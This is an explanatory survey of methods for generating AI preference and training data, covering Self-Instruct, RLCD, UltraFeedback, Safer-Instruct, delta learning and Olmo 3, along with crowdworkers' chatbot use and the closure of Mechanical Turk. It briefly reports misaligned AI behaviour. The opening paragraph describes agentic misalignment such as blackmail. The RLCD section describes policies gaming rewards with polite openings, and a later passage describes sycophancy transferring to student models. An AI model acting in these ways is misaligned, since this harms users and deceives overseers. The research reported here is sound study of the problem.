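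Some of Anthropic's recent evidence suggests that labels and examples are not enough. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's researchers studied agentic misalignment, in which a model working on a task takes harmful steps such as blackmail. Training on situations much like the tests reduced the bad behaviour on those tests but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well cut agentic misalignment by more than a factor of three, although this material looked nothing like the tests. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others also worked well. The researchers did not compare these methods with human labels.

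## Generating requests and replies as well as labels

A model that judges replies still needs requests and pairs of replies to compare. People had written many of the requests used for Constitutional AI. Between December 2022 and November 2023, four research groups published ways to produce requests and replies with little new human work. Developers now use some of these methods to train open models.

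### Growing requests from a handwritten seed

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training material. They used the pretrained model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote an initial pool of 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example of the task done properly. They then enlarged the pool in repeated rounds.

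1. They drew eight instructions from the pool, six handwritten and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and had GPT-3 add new ones to the list.
2. They asked GPT-3 whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one that sorts things into a few categories.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input for the task, if it needed one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it wrote the category first and then an input to match. In the usual order, GPT-3 tended to write inputs of only one kind. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
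4. A program discarded faulty or repetitive material and added the rest to the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each handwritten one, and 82,439 examples.

Repetition is an obvious danger when a model keeps reading its own earlier output. The program measured the overlap between each new instruction and every instruction in the pool with ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order:

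overlap = 2 × words in the shared series / total words in both texts

A new instruction entered the pool only if its overlap with every existing one was below 0.7. "Write a poem about autumn" and "Write a poem about the sea" have eleven words between them and share four in the same order. Counting the shared words in both instructions gives an overlap of 8/11, or 0.73, so the program would drop the second. "Compose some verses on the fall season" asks for much the same thing as the first but shares no words with it, so it would pass. The filter encourages varied wording, but not necessarily varied subjects. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) varies the subjects directly by giving the model a topic and a type of instruction and having it write requests that fit both.

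One of the Self-Instruct researchers checked 200 of the examples GPT-3 had generated. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and every part was sound in 54%.

Training on this flawed material still raised GPT-3's average overlap with the reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8. Some of GPT-3's gain probably came from learning to answer and then stop, which a model can learn even from examples whose answers are wrong. The original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have.

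Self-Instruct generates requests and replies but no comparisons. It depends on people less than many later projects do, because it uses GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. Stanford trained its open model Alpaca on requests and answers from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model that had been trained on human feedback. Alpaca's developers needed few people of their own, partly because OpenAI had already paid for human judgements.

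### Opposite prompts

AI feedback usually starts with two replies to the same prompt. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these are often about equally good, which makes the labels unreliable. In one of their examples, both replies helped a user to insult someone, yet the labelling model gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. They instead ask for a good reply and a bad one, so nobody has to compare them afterwards.

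Suppose a user who is going away for two weeks asks how to keep some houseplants alive.

1. A program makes two copies of the conversation. Just before the point where the assistant's reply begins, it inserts a description in brackets. One copy has "giving a helpful response" and the other has "giving an unhelpful response".
2. The same pretrained model continues both copies. In the first it might suggest watering the plants well, moving them out of direct sun and asking a neighbour to look in. In the second it might remark that houseplants often die.
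3. The program records the first reply as chosen and the second as rejected.
4. The researchers then follow the usual steps of RLHF, with many such pairs in place of human comparisons.

If the conversation already contains assistant replies, the program attaches the opposite description to them. The good reply then follows replies marked unhelpful, which sharpens the contrast.

For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions to match the 16 principles Anthropic had used for labelling. They kept the wording within each pair as similar as possible so that the replies would differ in little besides the intended quality. They also removed many mentions of politeness, because policies quickly learned to earn a higher reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

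The requests came from slightly more than 40,000 helpfulness conversations in the HH dataset and a similar number of harmlessness conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore supplied all the requests for these two tasks, and a model generated the new replies.

Yang and colleagues trained two versions of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, each with 7 billion parameters, one using this method and the other using ordinary AI feedback. People then compared 200 pairs of replies on an eight-point scale, and the team converted each rating into two scores, one per reply, that add up to 9.

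| Model that made the training data | Test | Opposite prompts | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 5.88 | 3.12 |
| 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 5.62 | 3.38 |
| 30 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| 30 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 4.71 | 4.29 |

The advantage nearly disappeared with the larger model. The researchers also ran a test in which they kept the pairs from the opposite prompts but had the model that wrote them choose the better reply. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in about 86% of cases, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With the larger model, the figures were 47% for helpfulness and 55% for harmlessness. A small model could apparently write a bad answer on request more reliably than it could recognise one, so the method mainly helps people who have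 only a weak model.

The experiments did not include a policy trained on human labels. The nearest substitute is a test on 2,000 of the crowdworkers' comparisons. The better of the two RLCD preference models, trained on replies to opposite prompts, matched the workers' choices 66.7% of the time on helpfulness but only 55.9% on harmlessness, a little better than guessing. Meta's preference models for Llama 2, which were trained on human comparisons, reached 72.0% and 74.7%.

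Ordinary AI feedback did worse than guessing on harmlessness, at 45.7% with the larger model. Adding Anthropic's worked examples to the labelling prompt raised this to 57.0%, but the resulting policy gave almost every user the same evasive reply. When a user said they had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the policy apologised and said it was not sure how it could help.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that opposite prompts do not always produce a better and a worse reply, because models misunderstand instructions and their output varies at random. It has the model score the two replies afterwards, again using contrasting prompts. This should catch some mislabelled pairs, but it brings back the scoring step that the method had removed, and a weak model may judge its own replies poorly.

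### Many writers and one judge

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general dataset of comparisons for developers of open models, since existing public datasets were small or covered few subjects. The new dataset has 340,025 comparisons, about twice as many as the HH dataset.

1. They gathered 63,967 requests from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT.
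2. For each request, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, which made the replies more varied.
3. GPT-4 read all four replies together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers had written a detailed guide to what each score meant, and GPT-4 had to explain its scores.
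4. Averaging the four scores gives each reply a single number, which determines the preferred reply in each pair.

Four replies form six pairs, so the requests could have yielded almost 384,000 comparisons. Ties probably account for most of the missing 11%.

Averaging gives the four criteria equal weight, so high scores on some can offset a low score on another. A reply that scores 5 on three of them and 2 on truthfulness averages 4.25, which is higher than the average for a reply that scores 4 on all of them. A developer who cares more about truthfulness than helpfulness can reweight the published scores, which is impossible with a single human choice between A and B.

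The researchers trained a preference model with 13 billion parameters on these scores alone. It matched 66.7% of the workers' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. After they added three human-made datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the figure rose to 71.0%. On OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which neither version had trained on, the human data made almost no difference (65.1% without, 65.2% with). The human labels therefore seem to have taught the model more about what particular groups of annotators preferred than about what people prefer in general.

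Evidence that the data improve an assistant comes mostly from GPT-4, which also made the labels. On three sets of test requests, GPT-4 chose the trained policy's replies over its competitors' 69.7% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the model it started from. The team checked these judgements by having three students compare some of the same replies. On 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, the policy's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. The gap was larger on one test, UltraChat, where the policy's win rate was 61.0% according to GPT-4 and 46.3% according to the students.

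GPT-4 agreed with individual students about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, because ties counted as a third option. GPT-4 differed most from the students on reasoning problems, such as mathematics and code. An expert who worked out the correct answers reached judgements close to the students'. GPT-4's scores are therefore least dependable on reasoning problems, where a fluent answer can be wrong.

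The dataset also contained simpler errors. In late 2023, the data company Argilla noticed that some replies had an overall score of 10 out of 10 but a highly negative written critique. Cui and colleagues later corrected the scores. Anyone who read the score and the critique together could have seen the problem, but few people read individual records in a dataset of this size. Anthropic's researchers had read their workers' conversations, so they were at least likely to notice such errors.

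### Working backwards from a bad answer

Safety data are especially hard to generate automatically because well-trained models often decline to write the harmful requests and replies required. Shi and colleagues avoided this in *Safer-Instruct* by starting with harmful text that people had already written. They drew on an idea from Meta. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model write requests that existing web pages could answer. Meta used those pages as good answers, whereas Shi and colleagues used the harmful texts as bad ones.

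1. They trained LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations in reverse, so that it learned to produce a request from a reply.
2. They gave it 22,217 texts containing hate speech, sexual content, illegal advice or talk of self-harm, mostly from Reddit and X. For a post about getting out of a parking fine dishonestly, it might write a request for tips on doing so.
3. GPT-4 judged whether each request was unsafe to answer, and the researchers kept only the unsafe ones.
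4. GPT-4 wrote a reply to each of these, then judged its own reply. If the reply passed, it became the preferred one, and the original text became the rejected one.

The filters removed more than half of the material and left 10,254 comparisons. Only 28% of the self-harm material passed. One of the researchers read 200 of the finished comparisons and found 96% valid in every part, compared with 54% for Self-Instruct.

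To test the HH dataset against automatically produced data, the team trained two copies of Alpaca, one on 9,000 comparisons from each source. Both sets had equal amounts of helpfulness and safety data. GPT-4 then judged whether the two models' replies to 900 requests were safe.

| Source of the test requests | Trained on HH | Trained on Safer-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HH dataset | 86.0% safe | 94.7% safe |
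| BeaverTails | 81.7% safe | 90.0% safe |
| Safer-Instruct | 47.7% safe | 73.0% safe |
| Average | 71.8% safe | 85.9% safe |

The lead is 14 points overall, but about 8.5 without the requests from the team's own pipeline. Claude 3, as a second judge, gave similar results. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, the HH version scored 3.03 and the other scored 4.78. Alpaca had scored 4.43 before either kind of training.

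This is a poor result for the HH data, but it is little evidence about human judgement. Both models first learned to imitate the preferred replies. GPT-4 wrote those replies in one dataset, while an early Anthropic model wrote the ones in the HH harmlessness data, most of which were harmful or unhelpful. Shi and colleagues suggest that the gap on MT-Bench also arises because the HH data encourage models to ask follow-up questions, which GPT-4 tends to mark down, and because GPT-4 gives higher scores to models trained on its own output.

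In another version, the researchers replaced every preferred reply with the same one-sentence apology. The resulting model gave safe replies 95.0% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the model trained on GPT-4's replies. Refusals evidently score well on this measure, and many of GPT-4's replies were little more than that apology.

GPT-4 was also an inconsistent teacher. Its replies were safe for only 59.7% of the requests from this pipeline, even though it had judged such requests unsafe to answer. Shi and colleagues warn that a student model can inherit and amplify its teacher's biases, and that the filter will miss dangers that GPT-4 does not recognise.

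The pipeline still relied on people's work. ShareGPT's users wrote the conversations that taught LLaMA to work backwards from replies to requests, and users of Reddit and X wrote many of the rejected replies. The hate speech came from a collection of 39,565 comments that 7,912 annotators had labelled for an earlier project. Those annotators had already done some of the unpleasant reading that a new safety dataset would otherwise require.

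### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

By 2025, developers of open models had mostly settled on a procedure like UltraFeedback's. For Tülu 3, an open recipe, the Allen Institute for AI generated replies to 271,000 requests with some of the strongest available models and scored them with GPT-4o. The scoring cost about $10,000, probably far less than Anthropic paid its workers for fewer comparisons.

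Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that neither the strong models nor the judge was essential. They had two small models from the same family answer each request and always treated the larger model's reply as the better one. They kept Tülu 3's requests and its 8-billion-parameter starting model.

| Comparisons used for training | Average on 11 benchmarks |
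|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen pairs, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's own comparisons | 63.0 |

The best of the small models scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, so the trained model did much better than the models it learned from. In 80.5% of the pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger model's reply is better. Producing the replies took about 6% of the computing needed for Tülu 3's.

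A small experiment with bold section headings illustrates how this can work. The researchers took a Llama model that used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Imitation moves a model towards its examples, and when the model learned to imitate answers with three headings, its average fell to 4.4. When it trained with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. A comparison pushes a model in the direction of the difference between two answers, in this case towards more headings, without indicating where to stop.

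Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting things into two classes. Each model is an arrow, and its accuracy depends on how closely the arrow lines up with the correct one. Let a be that alignment, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The student can improve if:

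(a of stronger teacher − a of weaker teacher) × (1 − a of student²) > a of student × shared error

The shared error measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's mistakes. If a student is right 80% of the time and its teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, their alignments are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is about 0.28 × 0.35, or 0.10. The student improves if the shared error is below about 0.12. With more than 2,000 dimensions, random errors rarely line up, and at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would help. Language models are much more complicated, and models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes, so the proof shows only that such learning is possible.

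The method has limits even in the original experiments. The team built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in quality within a pair widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters, with the 32-billion or 14-billion model made the student worse. The researchers suspect that when both replies are much better than the student's own, training against the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

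### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that uses this method on a larger scale. The models that reason at length before answering were trained on comparisons for 200,000 requests. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters wrote all the preferred replies, and Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion wrote all the rejected ones. The developers could not easily assemble a pool of many models like UltraFeedback's, because few open reasoning models revealed their reasoning. They had also found that further training Olmo to imitate the larger Qwen model's replies made it worse, but that the same replies were useful when paired with bad ones.

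The requests show how much the field's interests have changed since 2022. About a fifth concern mathematics or programming, which the HH dataset hardly covers, and only 6% concern safety. The largest group, 40,701 requests, comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another 32,778 come from UltraFeedback.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, on a programming test from 75.8 to 81.9, and for general chat from 69.1 to 78.6. Safety hardly changed, and accuracy in following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6. A later stage of reinforcement learning raised it above 83.9. For many of the requests in that later stage, programs check the answer, for instance by running the code, instead of relying on preferences.

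### Learning the writer instead of the quality

A fixed pair of writers carries a risk that UltraFeedback's designers had tried to avoid by mixing many models. If the stronger model likes bullet points and the weaker one doesn't, a student can satisfy the training data by learning to use bullet points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this into a formula. Suppose someone guesses the preferred reply from a single feature of style:

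accuracy of the guess = ½ + ½ × |rate in stronger model − rate in weaker model|

If the stronger model uses bold type in 70% of its replies and the weaker one in 30%, a guess based on bold type alone will pick the stronger model's reply 70% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because the rates stay the same. When replies come from many models and a judge picks the winner, a model that often uses bold type sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so bold type is a much weaker clue to the winner.

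The researchers found such clues in real pairs of models. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters wrote the longer reply 82% of the time when paired with the 0.6-billion version. In another pair, the lengths were about equal, but a simple program using only formatting still separated the two models' answers to school mathematics problems fairly well. For a third pair, it separated them perfectly.

They then trained a small Olmo 2 model on the same set of requests with different replies. Comparisons from many models, ranked by a model judge, raised its average score by 4.8 percentage points. Comparisons from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Drawing replies from nine models without a judge improved on single pairs for three of the four models tested, but remained well behind the judged data.

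This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data with a single pair for both Tülu 3 and an Olmo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Both results may be right, because Curci and colleagues did not test the same Qwen 2.5 pair or starting models. They also did not remove the stylistic clues and train again, which would have shown whether the clues caused the damage. For now, a single pair looks like a cheap option that sometimes works as well as a judge and sometimes fails. The developers of Olmo 3 combined strong–weak pairs with judged ones for their models that answer without long reasoning, and reported that the two kinds complemented each other.

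A student can also pick up faults unrelated to the subject of the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can pass to a student through comparisons on neutral subjects. The data it tested included the comparisons for Olmo 3's non-reasoning models. If this finding holds, removing flattering replies from a dataset would not be enough to stop the student from learning to flatter.

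### The people behind the teacher

Most of these pipelines also depend on human work that their own descriptions of labour leave out. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human preferences before anyone used it as a judge. The Tülu 3 model had already learned from answers written by people and by GPT-4o before it was improved. Self-Instruct's GPT-3 and RLCD's LLaMA are exceptions because both were only pretrained, but Self-Instruct still needed handwritten tasks to generate its requests, and RLCD took its requests from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

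The table shows which components each pipeline automated. "Partly" means that models made some of the material and people made the rest.

| Pipeline | Requests | Replies | Labels | Criteria | Quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Yes, from 175 handwritten tasks | Yes | None made | No | Yes |
| RLCD | No | Yes | Yes | No | Format only |
| UltraFeedback | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
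| Safer-Instruct | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delta learning | Partly | Yes | Yes | None used | No |
| Olmo 3, reasoning models | Partly | Yes | Yes | None used | Yes |

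## What people still do in making preference data

Developers who automate preference data decide openly which tasks to give to models, but crowdworkers can also have a chatbot do their work without telling anyone. By mid-2023, many were doing so.

### Crowdworkers with chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries they submitted in one task. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, the researchers paid workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

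The researchers trained their own detector of machine-written text because existing ones were not good enough. GPTZero, for example, caught only six of ten summaries they had produced with ChatGPT. For training, they used 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier version of the task, before ChatGPT existed, and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The detector was right about 99% of the time on summaries it had not seen, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were also new to it.

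The detector put the probability that a model had written the summary above 50% for 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%), and at 98% or more for 15 (33%). The researchers had also recorded the workers' keystrokes, which mostly supported the detector's results. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. Another 13 contained pasted text but hardly any of the abstract's wording, and the detector attributed ten of these to a model.

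With so few summaries, the margins of error are wide. The lower estimate is consistent with a true rate of 20% to 45%, and the higher one with 31% to 61%. The researchers also warned that workers might use chatbots less for tasks that chatbots are less suited to.

A larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform that mostly serves academic researchers, produced similar results. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the summarising task to 168 workers in July 2023 without mentioning chatbots, and estimated that about a third used one. They then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging it. The estimate was 28% for workers under no restrictions. It fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a chatbot and showed them the abstract as an image, so they could not copy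 the text. Asking people to use their own words made almost no difference.

Asking workers afterwards was not reliable either. The researchers had strong evidence that 31 people had used a model, such as impossibly fast completion times or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. Checking quality would not have exposed them, since the summaries that the detector attributed to models kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones did (40% against 31%). The summaries attributed to models were also much more alike, which is a problem for anyone studying how people differ.

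Writing requests for a preference dataset is similar to this task, because the worker has to produce text. But a worker choosing between two replies can paste both into a chatbot and submit its choice, which leaves no text for a detector to examine. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how often workers delegate comparisons, and an employer would find this delegation harder to notice. If workers do delegate, the employer pays for human work but gets a label that a model could have supplied for a few cents. The HH dataset probably has little of this problem, because Anthropic's workers made their choices before ChatGPT existed.

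### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the source of most of the regular workers' HH comparisons, on September 30, 2026. Amazon wrote on the Mechanical Turk website that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided to close this one "following an assessment", but gave no other reason. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon services for labelling and reviewing data.

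Mechanical Turk's users had about five weeks' notice that it was closing. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that the news broke on August 25 and that Amazon emailed users two days later. Only some users had seen a notice on the site before the email, and most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard from one another. More than 500,000 people were once signed up. Researchers can no longer repeat Anthropic's data collection on the same platform, for instance to see whether the people who worked there would now judge the same replies differently.

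Much of the recent testimony about conditions on Mechanical Turk comes from worker organisers. Krystal Kauffman, who relied on the platform for full-time work after an illness, became an organiser in 2020 with Turkopticon, a worker-run group. She describes faulty algorithms that suspended accounts, employers who rejected finished work in bulk, and security rules that could ban family members for sharing an internet connection. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, adds in the *In These Times* article "What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race" that employers could refuse to pay without consequences, and that workers could spend hours disputing this. In recent years Turkopticon helped more than 1,000 people overturn mistaken suspensions.

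Both writers campaign for data workers and hear from people in difficulty, so their accounts are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it did. Pawloski also cites a survey by the Pew Research Center, an independent polling organisation, in which more than half of the workers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. But Pew published it in 2016, and it covered all kinds of tasks, so it is weak evidence of what people have earned from preference data since 2023.

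Pay depended heavily on who posted the task. Veselovsky and his co-authors paid $1 per summary on Mechanical Turk, which they estimated came to $15 an hour, and £9 to £10 an hour on Prolific. But a worker with a fair employer was still subject to the platform's rules on suspensions and rejected work.

According to Pawloski, the competitors Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific had taken a growing share of the market before the closure.

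### Sending only some comparisons to people

Developers can buy less human judgement and choose more carefully where to use it. *RLTHF*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, has a model label every comparison and sends people the ones the model probably got wrong.

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. A preference model learns from those labels, then scores the same pairs. The researchers subtract the score of the reply that GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, and sort the comparisons by the result.
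3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so they keep it. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern, so they reverse it without asking anyone. People start labelling at the point where the gaps are no longer negative enough for an automatic reversal.
4. A new preference model trains on the more reliable labels and the human ones, with each human label repeated four times. The cycle then starts again.

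Suppose GPT-4o prefers a reply that recommends a particular bus route. The label stays if the preference model scores that reply 3 points ahead, and changes if the model scores it 3 points behind. If the reply is only half a point behind, a person might decide. The actual thresholds depend on the shape of the distribution, and the researchers re-estimate them in each round.

On the HH data, this process used 6% of the human labels, or roughly 9,700. Accuracy on test comparisons rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. The researchers then relabelled the whole dataset with the final preference model and trained a policy on the result with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the policy's replies over the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained on all the human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels alone.

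But nobody labelled anything new for this experiment. Whenever the method called for a person, the researchers used the label from their corrected version of the HH dataset. They had made the corrections with a preference model trained on all the human labels, so the experiment depended on far more human work than the 6%. The corrected labels were also easy for a preference model to learn. People judging a stream of difficult cases would probably make more mistakes, although the researchers hope that a lighter workload would make them more careful.

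A further test started from a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini. With the full method, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. It reached only 75.7% without any human labels, and only 75.8% when people labelled the suspicious comparisons but the researchers neither repeated those labels nor left out doubtful ones. Finding the likely mistakes was not enough, because a few thousand correct labels had little effect while many wrong ones remained in the training data.

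*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) describes a way to predict where a human label will help. The researchers collected both human and model labels for about 10,000 comparisons, then trained a model to predict how good a preference model any given mixture of the two would produce. A program uses these predictions to choose which comparisons people should label. The mixtures it chose produced better preference models than either kind of label alone. Human judgement helped most with requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. But people and models must both label thousands of comparisons before the program can learn to choose.

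*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* does not choose which comparisons people label. Its method, CW-PO, takes human labels for a random 30% of the data and uses them to train a very small preference model, which then labels the other 70%. A larger policy trains only on that 70%, and each comparison counts in proportion to the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

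Here P is the probability that the small model gives, under the Bradley–Terry formula, to the reply it scores higher. A comparison has a weight of 0.9 when P is 95%, 0.1 when P is 55%, and zero when P is 50%.

The table compares the two methods with training on all the human labels in the combined HH data. Each score is the percentage of cases in which a judge preferred the trained policy to its starting model. The two methods used different judges, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

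| Method and policy | Human labels used | Score with those labels | Score with all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTHF, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters | 6% | 58.1 | 55.7 |
| CW-PO, OPT with 1.3 billion | 30% | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| CW-PO, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion | 30% | 75.2 | 72.7 |

CW-PO therefore beat full human labelling with one pair of models and lost with the other. It won with both pairs when the researchers used the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. In another test, it scored 70.3 with 20% of the human labels, against 69.7 for all of them. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

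Another weakness of the comparison is that the policies had different starting models. Before preference training, each policy learned to imitate the chosen replies, which in CW-PO the small model had picked. A policy with a worse starting model has more room to improve on it. The judge was also a preference model rather than a person.

The small models matched the workers' choices on only about 63–64% of the combined HH data, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the workers. But in an earlier experiment, the researchers kept only the 30% of the small models' labels with the highest confidence, and the resulting policies did better on average than policies trained on human labels.

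RLTHF sends many difficult comparisons to people, while CW-PO almost ignores them. But both methods reduce the influence of doubtful labels on training, which could account for much of the improvement in a dataset where up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. Developers who start with carefully made labels might therefore save less by using either method.

### Human checks on millions of comparisons

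*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger collection. The company Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People took part only in the first stage, which produced about 1 million comparisons, so they checked at most about 4% of the final set.

That first stage ran for eight rounds. Annotators carefully labelled a "gold" set, while language models labelled a larger "silver" set for training. In each round, Skywork trained a preference model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. It then looked for up to eight similar comparisons for each one the model got wrong, up to four for each one it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new comparisons, with related examples from the gold set in their instructions.

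In the second stage, Skywork automatically filtered tens of millions of comparisons, using what it had learned. One filter was a preference model trained only on the human-checked labels to approximate what the annotators would have chosen.

In Skywork's best-known result, a preference model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Skywork's tests of the labelling process are more relevant to the role of people. In an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the initial preference model. In a test of a single round, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points.

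How the annotators worked made a large difference. Skywork had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (initial model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

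The first set-up resembles how many crowdworkers label ready-made pairs. Its gain of 0.4 points is too small to mean much, since preference models trained on the three sets before relabelling differed by up to 0.6. Under the full procedure, annotators had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, though they made the final decision themselves. Skywork counts the result as human annotation, but it might be more accurate to call it a human decision based on evidence that software collected.

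Skywork's results suggest that Anthropic's 2022 data was worse because workers did not check facts, and that a person without time or tools may add little to what a model can already do. In Skywork's full procedure, annotators had to follow written criteria for each comparison instead of giving their own preferences, which Skywork acknowledges can leave out minority tastes. Skywork also could not afford to use the newest reasoning models as labellers in 2025, so the gap between people and models may have narrowed since.

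### A dataset labelled only by people

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, who could search the web but not use language models. Models still wrote the replies, as in the HH dataset, and the requests came from two public collections of chatbot conversations.

The researchers give three reasons for avoiding GPT-4 as a labeller. It matched the right answers only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models. It also tends to favour its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. Third, OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of data that its models have labelled. Nvidia wanted businesses to use the dataset freely, so model labels might not have served its purpose even if they were cheaper or better.

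Annotators who compared answers on science and mathematics for Nvidia's dataset needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed experience as software engineers, and those who judged answers in languages other than English had to be fluent in them. These three areas make up 54% of the dataset and include 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. The HH dataset is only in English. However, Nvidia removed requests and replies that might be unsafe, so its dataset does not replace the comparisons that Anthropic's red-teamers made.

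Three to five people independently judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. The researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together and averaged them. The work therefore took at least 121,000 individual ratings, although it covered only about a quarter as many comparisons as the HH dataset has.

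This method produces clean labels partly by removing disagreement. Suppose five people give ratings of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The three closest ratings are −2, −2 and −1. Their average is about −1.7, which rounds to −2, so the dataset records a clear preference for the first reply, although two of the five people preferred the second. If the three closest ratings had been more than two points apart, the researchers would have dropped the comparison.

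The published agreement score, a weighted kappa of 0.89 where 1 is perfect, covers only the ratings that remained after filtering, so it cannot be compared with the 63% agreement that Anthropic measured on unfiltered choices. Wang and colleagues treat a large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that someone missed something important. A developer interested in how people's values differ would want to keep the subjective tasks.

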